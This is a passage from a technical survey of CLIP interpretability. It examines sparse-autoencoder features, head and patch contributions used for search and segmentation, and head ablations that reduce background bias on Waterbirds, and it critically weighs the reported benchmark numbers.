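| TopK, $k=64$ | about 310 | 17.2% | 238 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | about 610 | 1.1% | 134 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | about 1,550 | 0.2% | 125 |
| Matryoshka, short lists favoured | about 1,050 | 0.7% | 140 |

The last version's reconstructions have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the original embeddings, far above the 0.58 that Gordon and colleagues measured for SpLiCE. But it uses about 1,050 features for a 768-dimensional embedding, so nearly perfect reconstruction is unsurprising, and the list of features is too long to read. The TopK models have more active features than $k$ allows, probably because the evaluation didn't enforce the limit. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only the strongest features, the Matryoshka models did better than a TopK model trained with $k=32$,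 except on the shortest lists, where they did slightly worse.

A feature's name counted as valid only if the feature's cosine with the best word exceeded 0.42 and was at least twice its cosine with the second-best word. Each feature could have only one name. Even the best model in the table had valid names for only 238 of its 6,144 features, or 4%.

This test is strict and somewhat arbitrary. A good feature for blue could fail because the vocabulary also contains "bleu" and "blau". The 0.42 threshold depends on how the word embeddings are prepared. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's learned offset from the embeddings, even the best matches reached only 0.15 to 0.2, so they left the offset in. The true share of features with a fitting word is therefore uncertain, but many features will probably lack a reliable name.

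A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. Suppose an SAE has features for "dog" and "poodle". The "poodle" direction can include everything that poodles share with other dogs, so the SAE reduces its sparsity penalty by leaving "dog" inactive for poodles. A user who counts dogs with the "dog" feature would then miss the poodles. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates this problem, known as feature absorption, in a toy model with 20 features. In a plain SAE, the general features did not activate when the more specific features under them did.

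That work addresses this with a different kind of Matryoshka SAE, which nests groups of features in the dictionary instead of nesting the number of active features. The first few features have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. This makes the SAE more likely to keep general features active. *CFM* (2026) applies this design to image patches in CLIP's 512-dimensional space. Its dictionary has 8,192 features in six groups, the smallest with about 66.

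### Features for images only or texts only

The naming step assumes that a direction learned from images points towards the text embedding of the right word. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, give a reason for doubt. They trained SAEs on images and captions together, for CLIP and three other models, and gave each feature a modality score:

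$$\frac{\text{mean activation on images}}{\text{mean activation on images}+\text{mean activation on texts}}$$

Most features scored close to 0 or 1, so they responded almost only to texts or almost only to images. Yet many of their directions separated images from texts poorly. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's cutoff. If a "dog" feature has a value of 0.5 for pictures of dogs and 0.4 for captions about dogs, a cutoff of 0.45 makes it activate only for the pictures, even though its direction is closely related to both.

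In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for the same concept also differ between images and captions. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then paired features that were active on matching images and captions. The activations of the two baseball features had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58.

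When an SAE has to represent both directions with a single feature, the best direction for that feature is halfway between them. If the cosine between the two directions is $\rho$, the feature loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of each one's squared length, which is 21% for baseball. An SAE with enough features avoids this loss by learning a separate feature for each direction, which explains why so many features respond to only one kind of input.

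Lee and colleagues therefore keep the two SAEs separate and pair their features afterwards, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation. They tested this pairing on CLIP's ViT-B/32 by comparing images and texts using only their feature activations.

| Method | Correct caption ranked first, MSCOCO | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | Reconstruction error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 6.1% | 15.7% | 0.118 |
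| Shared SAE, trained to align images and texts | 7.1% | 26.6% | 0.134 |
| Two SAEs, paired afterwards | 16.0% | 25.1% | 0.116 |

Pairing clearly helps with captions, but all three ImageNet accuracies are far below the 61.9% that Peirone and colleagues measured with the same model's original embeddings. Features that reconstruct images and texts well separately may not preserve the connection between them.

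*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the problem by making the embeddings sparse during CLIP's training. Most of the resulting features respond to both images and texts. But this produces a new model, so the method can't explain a CLIP model already in use.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measure this by pairing each direction in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average cosine is as high as possible:

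$$\mathrm{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing and $n$ is the number of directions. Identical dictionaries score 1. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision model that learns without text, scored about 0.5 when only the random seed changed. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect. Fel and colleagues interpret 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survive, but the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner with cosine 0.5.

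SAEs trained on language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features recurred across seeds. SAEs trained with the penalty from the loss above were more stable than TopK SAEs.

The instability mostly affects rare features. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP. Stability was 0.16 across all features but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which account for about 99% of total activation. Common features such as "red" and "two women" typically recur, while rare ones such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts" may not. This is a drawback for auditing, where the user may be looking for a rare and unexpected concept.

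Fel and colleagues propose requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so $D=WA$, where $A$ holds the embeddings. This prevents directions from drifting to regions that contain no images. A relaxed version allows small deviations and reconstructs about as well as ordinary SAEs, but is much more stable. A stable dictionary can still be wrong, because the same misleading feature could appear in every run.

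Zhao and colleagues first test statistically whether CLIP's embeddings have preferred directions. They compute how unevenly the images are spread along the principal directions, then repeat the calculation after rotating each image's coordinates at random. The real value lay far outside the range of the rotated values for ImageNet photographs, but not for images of pure noise, where two versions of the test gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.81.

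The test shows that structure exists, but not that it corresponds to human concepts. To find concepts, Zhao and colleagues compute principal directions, then use a method called Varimax to rotate them so that each image depends strongly on a few directions and weakly on the rest. One rotated direction grouped pictures of butterflies feeding on flowers, while an unrotated one mixed furniture with animals.

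Varimax provably recovers the true concepts, up to order and sign, if the amounts of different concepts in an image are independent and are usually near zero but occasionally large. Photographs don't meet the first condition, since sand and sea, for example, often appear together. The concept directions must also be at right angles to each other, so there can be at most 512 of them in a ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions.

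Their reconstructions are closer to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's with a similar number of concepts. Rotation doesn't affect reconstruction, so this advantage comes from the principal directions. The comparison also favours their method because it lets an image have a nonzero weight on every concept, while SpLiCE's penalty sets most weights to zero.

### Comparing the two with concept cones

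Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe chosen and learned concepts with the same geometry. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all vectors that its directions can produce with nonnegative weights:

$$\mathcal{C}_D=\Big\{\sum_i\alpha_i d_i:\ \alpha_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cone contains (0.8, 0.4), which is half of each. It doesn't contain (0, 1), which would need a negative weight. SpLiCE's word vectors also define a cone, but Rocchi and colleagues take their chosen concepts from classifiers trained on human concept labels. They then ask how well a learned dictionary recovers these concepts, using several measures:

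- **Coverage** approximates each human concept with a few learned directions and nonnegative weights, and reports the share of squared length recovered. Without a sparsity penalty, the coverage of (0, 1) in the example is 0.64.
- **Alignment** averages two correlations, one between directions and one between activations, after matching each learned feature to its most similar human concept.
- **Predictability** ($R^2$) measures how well a linear function of all the learned activations predicts the human concepts.

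They compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained, random ones. The results below are for ImageNet, and none of the three models is a CLIP model.

| Model | Coverage, trained / random | Alignment, trained / random | $R^2$, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.77 / 0.27 |

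Random dictionaries have the highest coverage because their directions are spread across the whole space. In two dimensions, for example, up, down, left and right can be combined to produce any vector. Rocchi and colleagues therefore warn against using coverage alone. The trained SAEs have high predictability but almost no coverage in two of the models, so their features carry information about the human concepts but don't add up to the concepts' directions.

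On bird photographs, SAEs with the ordinary penalty covered 0.58 to 0.75 of the human concepts, compared with 0.14 to 0.25 for TopK SAEs. Random dictionaries covered 0.65 to 0.75, so this is weak evidence for the ordinary penalty, although SAEs with that penalty also had higher predictability. Larger dictionaries had higher coverage but lower alignment. Rocchi and colleagues recommend about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas Zaigrajew and colleagues' smallest models have eight times as many.

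### When each choice suits a user

A fixed vocabulary suits someone who can say in advance what to look for, such as an auditor checking a dataset for swimwear. It needs no training, works on a handful of images, and uses the same labels for every dataset. Users can add missing specialist terms. A fixed vocabulary is a poor choice when the reconstruction must replace the embedding in another system, or when the important concept has no common name.

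A learned dictionary suits someone who has many embeddings and wants to find unexpected patterns or train a classifier on the features. The user has to look at the images that activate each important feature before trusting its name, and should train several dictionaries with different seeds. A feature that appears in only one of them may still be real if its images clearly share something, and its absence from another dictionary is not evidence that CLIP lacks the concept.

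## Using heads and patches for image search and segmentation

Gandelsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that head and patch contributions can be used for image search and segmentation without further training. A head that specializes in colour can be used to find images with similar colours, and patch contributions can be used to outline the object that a text names. The evidence for outlining objects is much stronger, because several benchmarks measure it.

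### Searching by one property

Image search with CLIP normally compares whole embeddings, which mix subject, setting and style. To search by one property, Gandelsman and colleagues compare only the contributions of a single head:

$$s(I,I')=\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\,c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\rangle$$

They compute this score between a query image $I$ and every image $I'$ in a collection, then return the images with the highest scores. For one query, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned pictures with two objects.

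A long vector can also have a higher dot product with the query than a shorter vector that is closer in direction. Suppose a colour head contributes (1, 0) for a red query image, (0.9, 0.1) for another red image and (2, 2) for a purple one. The purple image ranks first because it scores 2 and the red one scores 0.9. Cosine similarity would rank the red image first, by 0.99 to 0.71. The head's average contribution $m$ also distorts the ranking, because the term $\langle m, c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\rangle$ raises the scores of the same images for every query. Subtracting $m$ from both images' contributions removes this term.

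The query can also be text. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* presents CLIP-InterpreT, a tool that ranks images by how well one head's contribution matches a text. Its examples include heads for locations, environments and colours.

Both studies give only example images as evidence, which can't show how often the search succeeds. Later quantitative work on heads and search addresses different questions. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* identified the heads whose individual removal improved retrieval, and found that removing them all together improved it further. This helps ordinary search, but doesn't test search by colour or texture. In *Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (2025), the user marks a region of the query image, and the method keeps the last-layer heads that attend most to that region. It therefore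 selects heads by the region they attend to, regardless of the property they encode.

A direct test would need images labelled for several properties, such as colour and shape. For each query image, one could count how many of the top ten results share its colour and how many share its shape. A colour head should return more colour matches than the whole embedding or other heads from the same layer, but not more shape matches.

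### Turning patch contributions into an outline

Segmentation means deciding which pixels belong to which object. Gandelsman and colleagues do this for one class at a time:

1. Embed a text such as "An image of a dog" to get $t$.
2. Score each patch by the dot product $\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},t\rangle$, which gives a heatmap.
3. Compute the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes and subtract it.
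4. Mark patches above a threshold as object and the rest as background.

Because the dot product is linear, the third step is the same as subtracting the average class embedding $\bar t$ from $t$:

$$\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},t\rangle-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},t_k\rangle=\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},\,t-\bar t\rangle$$

This removes whatever a patch contributes to all class texts alike. The following made-up scores show why that matters:

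| Patch | Score for "dog" | Average over classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Sky | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The raw scores are close, but after the subtraction only the dog's head has a positive score.

Subtracting the heatmap for one text from the heatmap for another shows which regions fit one description better than the other. A heatmap can also show the contributions from a single head. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the patches on the tower contributed most to the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France" in L22.H13, a head for geographic locations.

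### Outlines from neurons

In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues built heatmaps from neurons instead. Each neuron's second-order effects give it a direction in CLIP's shared space. For a given class, they selected the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the embedding of the class text. They averaged these neurons' activations at each patch, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and marked patches above 0.5 as part of the object.

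The resulting maps cover more of each object than maps of patch contributions, which tend to highlight only its most distinctive parts. This is probably because the neuron maps leave out the attention weights. They show the patches where the neurons are active, even if later heads copy little from those patches to the class token.

Ignoring the sign is a weakness, because neurons that push the embedding away from "dog" add to the heatmap in the same way as neurons that push it towards "dog".

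### How well the outlines fit

Both studies used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images with annotated outlines, and three measures, including pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union (mIoU). Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the method correctly assigns to object or background. Intersection over union is the number of pixels covered by both the prediction and the annotation, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. mIoU averages this over object and background.

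Mean average precision (mAP) needs no threshold. It ranks an image's pixels by heatmap score and, at each object pixel, computes the share of pixels up to that rank that belong to the object. It averages these shares within each image and then across images.

Suppose four of an image's ten pixels are on the object. A method marks four pixels as object, and three of them are correct. Pixel accuracy is 80%. The intersection over union is 3/5 for the object and 5/7 for the background, so their mean, the mIoU, is about 66%. A method that marked nothing would have an accuracy of 60% but an mIoU of 30%. If the heatmap ranks three object pixels first, then a background pixel, then the last object pixel, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 95%.

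The table gives pixel accuracy, mIoU and mAP in percent. Raw attention uses only the attention weights. The method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) traces a prediction back through the network's layers to the patches.

| Method | 2023 study | 2024 study, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67 / 43.83 / 76.05 | 69.6 / 49.8 / 80.0 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 / 47.47 / 78.29 | 68.9 / 49.1 / 79.7 |
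| Patch contributions | 75.21 / 54.50 / 81.61 | 76.5 / 58.1 / 84.1 |
| Neuron activations | not tested | 78.1 / 59.0 / 84.9 |

Patch contributions clearly beat the older methods in both studies, and neurons add a further 0.8 to 1.6 points.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) ranks the methods differently. It lists the same three scores for patch contributions but 79.70, 61.95 and 86.03 for the method by Chefer and colleagues. The identical scores suggest that Helbling, Meral and colleagues copied the row for patch contributions from the 2023 study, so the two rows may come from different models or settings. The advantage of patch contributions over older methods is therefore well supported only where one study ran all of them.

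Most of the benchmark's images show a single central object, so a method can score well by finding that object without knowing its class. DINO, a vision model trained without text, produces the same attention maps whatever class the user names. In the table by Helbling and colleagues, these maps still outperform patch contributions on all three measures, scoring 81.97, 69.44 and 86.12.

### Segmenting scenes with many classes

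Other benchmarks require a method to choose among many class names for each pixel, and their mIoU is an average over all the classes. Their scores are therefore much lower and not comparable with those above.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* segments such scenes with convolutional CLIP models. For each class, it selects the 20,000 neuron-head pairs whose directions best match the class name. It multiplies the neuron's activation map $Z^{n}$ by the head's heatmap for the class $L^{h}$, patch by patch, and adds up the products:

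$$\hat L=\sum_{r=1}^{20{,}000} Z^{n_r}\circ L^{h_r}$$

Combining the head and neuron maps gave an mIoU of 26.2% on PASCAL Context, a set of everyday scenes. MaskCLIP, an earlier training-free method, reached 22.8% with the same model, so the relative gain is 15%. MaskCLIP compares text with the last attention layer's value vectors, which are the transformed tokens before the attention weights are applied. Head maps alone scored 24.7% and neuron maps alone 16.5%, so much of the gain came from the heads.

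The best 100 pairs scored only 20.0%. Most of the 20,000 pairs match the class name weakly, so the result is poor evidence that individual pairs have accurate labels.

*Refining Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Regional Semantics and Visual Prototypes* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain over MaskCLIP with the smaller ResNet-50 model, from 18.5% to 24.4%. The method also collects the patches that the model classifies most confidently across the dataset and uses their averages as extra class vectors. The two studies used different models and image settings, so their scores don't show which method is better.

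Vision transformers do much better. Most current training-free methods change the last attention layer so that each patch gathers information mainly from similar patches, then compare the resulting patch vectors with class names. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CorrCLIPv2*, compare many of them:

| Method | Other models used | PASCAL Context, 59 classes | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
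| CLIP, unchanged | none | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| SC-CLIP | none | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| CorrCLIPv2 | outline generator, vision model, second CLIP model | 56.8% | 51.0% |

CorrCLIPv2 gets object outlines from a separate network and, in CLIP's last layer, lets patches exchange information mostly with others in the same outline. It also retrieves similar objects from about 118,000 unlabelled photographs and uses their features in the prediction. Its score therefore measures the whole system, in which CLIP mainly names the objects. Naming is difficult even with perfect outlines. On a benchmark with 150 classes, replacing the generated outlines with annotated ones raised the smaller version's mIoU from 33.2% to only 46.1%.

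Small differences in score between methods mean little unless the methods were evaluated under the same settings. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Window*, ran one method under three common evaluation settings, which differ in image size, window size and the wording of the classes. Its average score over eight benchmarks was 41.9%, 42.9% or 44.0%, depending on the setting.

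### Patch contributions in a current method

Most of these methods start from patch vectors, not from what each patch contributes to the class token. In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two locates objects better, using COCO photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. In one test, they averaged the vectors inside a box and picked the best-matching class name. In the other, they checked whether the patch that best matched an object's name lay inside its box. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16.

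| Vector for each patch | Correct class for the box | Best patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| Value vector, last layer | 8.4% | 21.8% |
| Contribution, fourth-to-last layer | 7.9% | 38.4% |
| Contribution, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% |

All four kinds of vector are tested on the same boxes, so object size can't explain the differences in their results. The final patch tokens are a weak baseline because CLIP discards them and never compares them with text during training. Comparing the value vectors with the last layer's contributions is more informative, since they differ mainly in how strongly each head attends to the patch. Even so, the best patch lies outside the box for about a third of the objects.

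TraceCLIP uses the contributions to give each patch a provisional class and a confidence, but not as the final segmentation, because deciding each patch separately produces ragged regions. In the last layer, it then weakens the exchange of information between patches separated by a confident boundary, and classifies the resulting patch vectors. Across eight benchmarks, this raised the average mIoU by 1.3 to 4.5 points over the best earlier training-free methods, without using other vision models.

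### What a highlighted patch means

Earlier layers mix information between tokens, so a highlighted patch's score may come from evidence elsewhere in the image. For example, if a collar helps CLIP recognize a dog, the heatmap may highlight the dog's body instead of the collar.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same mixing as a source of errors. For example, a cat in a dark cage may get a vector closer to "fence" than to "cat". To test whether context causes such errors, they averaged each object's vector with those of other objects of the same class, which raised mIoU by up to 31.2 points. But they used the correct labels to choose the other objects, which reveals part of the answer. When the smaller model had to find similar objects without labels, the average gain was 3.5 points. Some of that gain could come from smoothing out differences in pose or lighting.

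Segmentation scores don't reveal this mixing because they only measure how well the heatmap matches the object's outline. To test whether the collar affects the scores of the patches on the dog's body, one could cover the collar and run the whole model again.

A high segmentation score can be a sign that a heatmap explains CLIP poorly. If CLIP recognizes ducks partly by the water around them, an accurate map of its evidence should include the water, but the benchmark would count those pixels as errors.

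## Removing an unwanted cue from CLIP

CLIP can get the right answer for a bad reason, such as calling a bird a waterbird because there is a lake behind it. If the bird and the lake reach the embedding through different parts, a researcher can remove the lake's part and keep the bird's, without retraining the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the cue, such as the background.
2. Find the parts that carry it. These can be heads, directions inside heads, or words on a SpLiCE list.
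3. Remove those parts or rescale them.
4. Measure accuracy on the task that the cue was harming, and measure what else changed.

Both measurements matter because an edit can fix one error while causing another. It may also remove information that a different task needs. For example, when Madasu and colleagues removed the location heads from a ViT-B/16, the model became much worse at naming the country where a photograph was taken.

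### The Waterbirds test

Most of these experiments use Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographed birds on new backgrounds of either water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Half of the 5,794 test images have a mismatch, such as a landbird on water. Researchers also use the dataset for vision models trained without text, such as DINO.

Two types of bird and two types of background give four groups of images, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. It reveals failures that an average can hide. A model that always answered "landbird" would score 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

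### Removing location heads

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues read TextSpan's lists for the late heads and picked out the heads that represent geographic locations and kinds of place. They replaced the direct effects of these heads with averages and repeated the zero-shot classification of the birds. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the edit, with each model's worst group in bold.

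| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.1 → 94.3 | **45.6 → 57.5** | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 76.7 → 83.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.8 → 94.9 | **47.7 → 72.9** | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 69.8 → 62.3 | **37.2 → 43.3** | 77.0 → 84.1 |

The edit reduces the background's influence in all three models. In ViT-L, landbirds on land scored 47.1 points higher than landbirds on water before the edit and 22.0 points higher after it. So the background still has a large influence, either through heads the researchers didn't remove or through other routes.

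After the edit, ViT-H's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on waterbirds over water but rose on landbirds over both backgrounds, so the edit also made the model more likely to answer "landbird" in general. Its accuracy on the worst group stayed below 50%, the level expected from random guessing.

As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy reached 52.3% for ViT-B, 57.7% for ViT-L and 37.0% for ViT-H. In ViT-L, the best random set produced 10 of the 25.2 points gained, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the labels. But the best of five is a demanding control, and a random set can include location heads by chance. The average over many random sets would show more clearly how much the labels contribute.

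Later studies got smaller gains from the same method. Gentile and colleagues removed whole heads from ViT-L, which raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 68.0%. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported an increase from 44.5% to 61.8%. The studies may have removed different heads, because a person has to decide which lists of texts describe a location.

Yeo and colleagues also tested the method on CounterAnimal, a dataset of animals in common and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Removing the location heads lowered accuracy on the images with unusual surroundings, where it should have helped. Accuracy on those images fell from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L and also fell in the other two models. The task is to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and some of the removed heads probably carried information that helps separate them. A gain on Waterbirds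 is therefore weak evidence that an edit makes CLIP less dependent on backgrounds in general.

### Why mean and zero ablation differ

Gentile and colleagues set the heads to zero to avoid using images. The 2023 paper describes mean ablation in its main text, although a caption in its appendix mentions zeroing. The choice can affect the result because a head's average output may favour one class.

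CLIP answers "waterbird" when the image's dot product with $t_{\text{waterbird}}-t_{\text{landbird}}$ is positive. Suppose a location head adds 0.03 to this score on water backgrounds and −0.01 on land backgrounds, and the two backgrounds are equally common. The head's average contribution is then 0.01. Mean ablation replaces the head's contribution to every image's score with this average, while zero ablation removes the contribution entirely.

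| Image | Score from all other parts | Intact | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical landbird on water | −0.020 | 0.010, wrong | −0.010, right | −0.020, right |
| Unusual landbird on water | −0.005 | 0.025, wrong | 0.005, wrong | −0.005, right |
| Unusual waterbird on water | −0.005 | 0.025, right | 0.005, right | −0.005, wrong |

Both methods remove the difference between water and land. Zero ablation also moves every score towards "landbird", which improves the classification of some landbirds and worsens that of some waterbirds. This can raise or lower worst-group accuracy, depending on the sign of the average. Yeo and colleagues found no difference between the two methods for the heads they removed, which is expected if the average output of those heads hardly favours either class.

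Mean ablation also depends on the images used to compute the average. If most of them showed water, the average would be closer to 0.03, and the edited model would treat every bird as though it were partly on water.

### Removing single directions

A location head may also carry information about the bird, and removing the whole head would remove that too. SITH, a method by Gentile and colleagues, labels separate directions inside a head, so they can be removed individually. They gave the concept lists for all 4,096 directions in the last four layers of ViT-L to the language model GPT-5-mini, which rated from 1 to 5 how closely each list relates to backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero, so the heads can no longer write along those directions.

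| Edit to ViT-L | All images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads, zero ablation | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of random directions made the model slightly worse, so the improvement depends on which directions are removed. The advantage over removing whole heads is only 2.6 points, and it may not come from removing individual directions instead of whole heads. A language model chose the directions, whereas a person chooses the heads by reading TextSpan's lists. Using the same language model's ratings to choose whole heads could separate these two causes.

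Gentile and colleagues used the same approach to make CLIP less likely to retrieve unsafe images and captions. They had the language model rate each direction for seven kinds of content, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. They zeroed the directions rated 4 or 5 and set the singular values of those rated 3 to −1, which reverses the head's output along them. This treats the weaker matches more drastically than the stronger ones. The value is also −1 regardless of the direction's original strength, so a direction with a singular value of 0.5 would be reversed and made twice as strong.

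The test pool contained matched pairs of safe and unsafe items, and the goal was to retrieve the safe item even when the query was unsafe. The table shows how often the right safe item was among the top ten results. Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained for this task.

| Query | Unedited | Edited | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
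| Unsafe caption | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

The edit barely helped with unsafe queries, where Safe-CLIP did far better. Gentile and colleagues point out that their model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the unedited model does too. One likely reason for the weak result is that SITH edits only the image encoder, so an unsafe caption keeps its original embedding. The largest gain, 1.5 points, was for unsafe images, which pass through the edited encoder.

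The same tools can strengthen useful directions. For a given classification task, Gentile and colleagues described the class names with other concepts and scored each direction by how similar its own concepts were to these. They then multiplied each singular value by

$$\alpha_j=\max(0.8,\;R_j+\tau)$$

where $R_j$ is the direction's relevance score and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau=0.6$, for example, a direction with relevance 0.5 would become 10% stronger. One with relevance 0.1 would get a factor of 0.7, which the formula raises to 0.8 so that no direction disappears.

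Without using labelled images, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft. Random scaling factors lowered accuracy slightly on all three.

### Heads that link the background to the bird

Yeo and colleagues object that a label such as "locations" is too vague for choosing which heads to remove. A head with that label may represent the background itself or the association between water and waterbirds, and only the association causes the error. Removing heads that represent the background also destroys information the model could use to describe a scene.

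The Locate-Then-Correct method finds the harmful heads from the model's errors instead of text labels. It uses only images in which the bird and the background don't match. For each image, it finds the head that contributes most to the decision between the two classes. It then compares how often each head ranks first on images that CLIP gets wrong and on images it gets right.

| Head | First on wrong images | First on right images | Difference |
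|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | +35 |
| B | 20% | 55% | −35 |

In this made-up example, head A probably causes the errors, and head B probably recognizes the bird. In ViT-L, the method selected one head to remove and two to strengthen.

To check whether the heads behind the bird errors represent the background, Yeo and colleagues changed the task to naming the background and searched for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In ViT-B, the top head was different from the top head for the bird errors. Removing the heads found this way made the model much worse at naming backgrounds. Removing the heads behind the bird errors did less damage on that task, and it did little damage when the model had to name the bird and background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the heads behind the errors represent the association between bird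 and background.

Another possible explanation is that several heads represent the background, and removing one does little damage because the others still supply the information. A head that represents only water can also raise the score for "waterbird", because the text embedding of that word probably lies close to texts about water. When Yeo and colleagues matched the heads to image captions, the heads behind the errors responded to words for both the bird and the background. This gives their view some further support, but a head that represents the two separately would also respond to both. The distinction may also not apply to every bias, since for gender and occupation, the heads behind the errors were the same ones that represented gender.

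The correction has two parts. Yeo and colleagues mean-ablate the harmful heads, then strengthen the heads that recognize the bird. For the second part, they ask GPT-4o for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, embed each pair of contrasting descriptions, and take the difference $u$ between the two embeddings. They then change the head's contribution $c$ to

$$c+\frac{\langle c,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u$$

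This doubles the part of $c$ that lies along $u$. If $c=(0.3,0.4)$ and $u=(1,0)$, the result is $(0.6,0.4)$. The quality of the descriptions matters. One of the paper's example pairs, "water background" and "land background", would strengthen the cue that the method should remove.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
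| Remove harmful heads only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthen bird heads only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Choosing the right heads matters, since the same changes to random heads made all three models worse. But most of the gain comes from strengthening the bird heads. In ViT-L, removing the harmful head adds only 7.3 points by itself, and 1.7 points after the bird heads are strengthened. The final accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how completely the method removed the background cue.

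Worst-group accuracy also depends on the descriptions used. Across three sets of descriptions, its standard deviation was 2.9 points for ViT-L and 5.5 for ViT-H, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

The main version uses images with known backgrounds to find the heads. When Yeo and colleagues used CLIP's own guesses about the background instead, ViT-L and ViT-H did slightly better, but ViT-B fell from 73.3% to 61.8%. On CounterAnimal, the method raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

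Other methods can reduce this bias without any knowledge of the heads. Ortho-Cali, an older method that changes only the text embeddings of the classes, reached 73.3% with ViT-L in the same study, but only 18.1% with ViT-H. The best classifier or adapter that Yeo and colleagues trained on labelled images, without editing the heads, reached 83.7% with ViT-L. Adding the head edits to another trained classifier raised its worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 89.6%.

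### Heads that read written words

CLIP recognizes text in images, and that text can outweigh the objects shown. For example, CLIP may classify a picture of a cat as a goose if the word "goose" is written on it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* describes how to reduce these errors by suppressing the attention heads that respond to written text.

The study first trains a sparse dictionary of features for each attention head in the last fifth of the layers. It then looks for reading heads with either of two scores:

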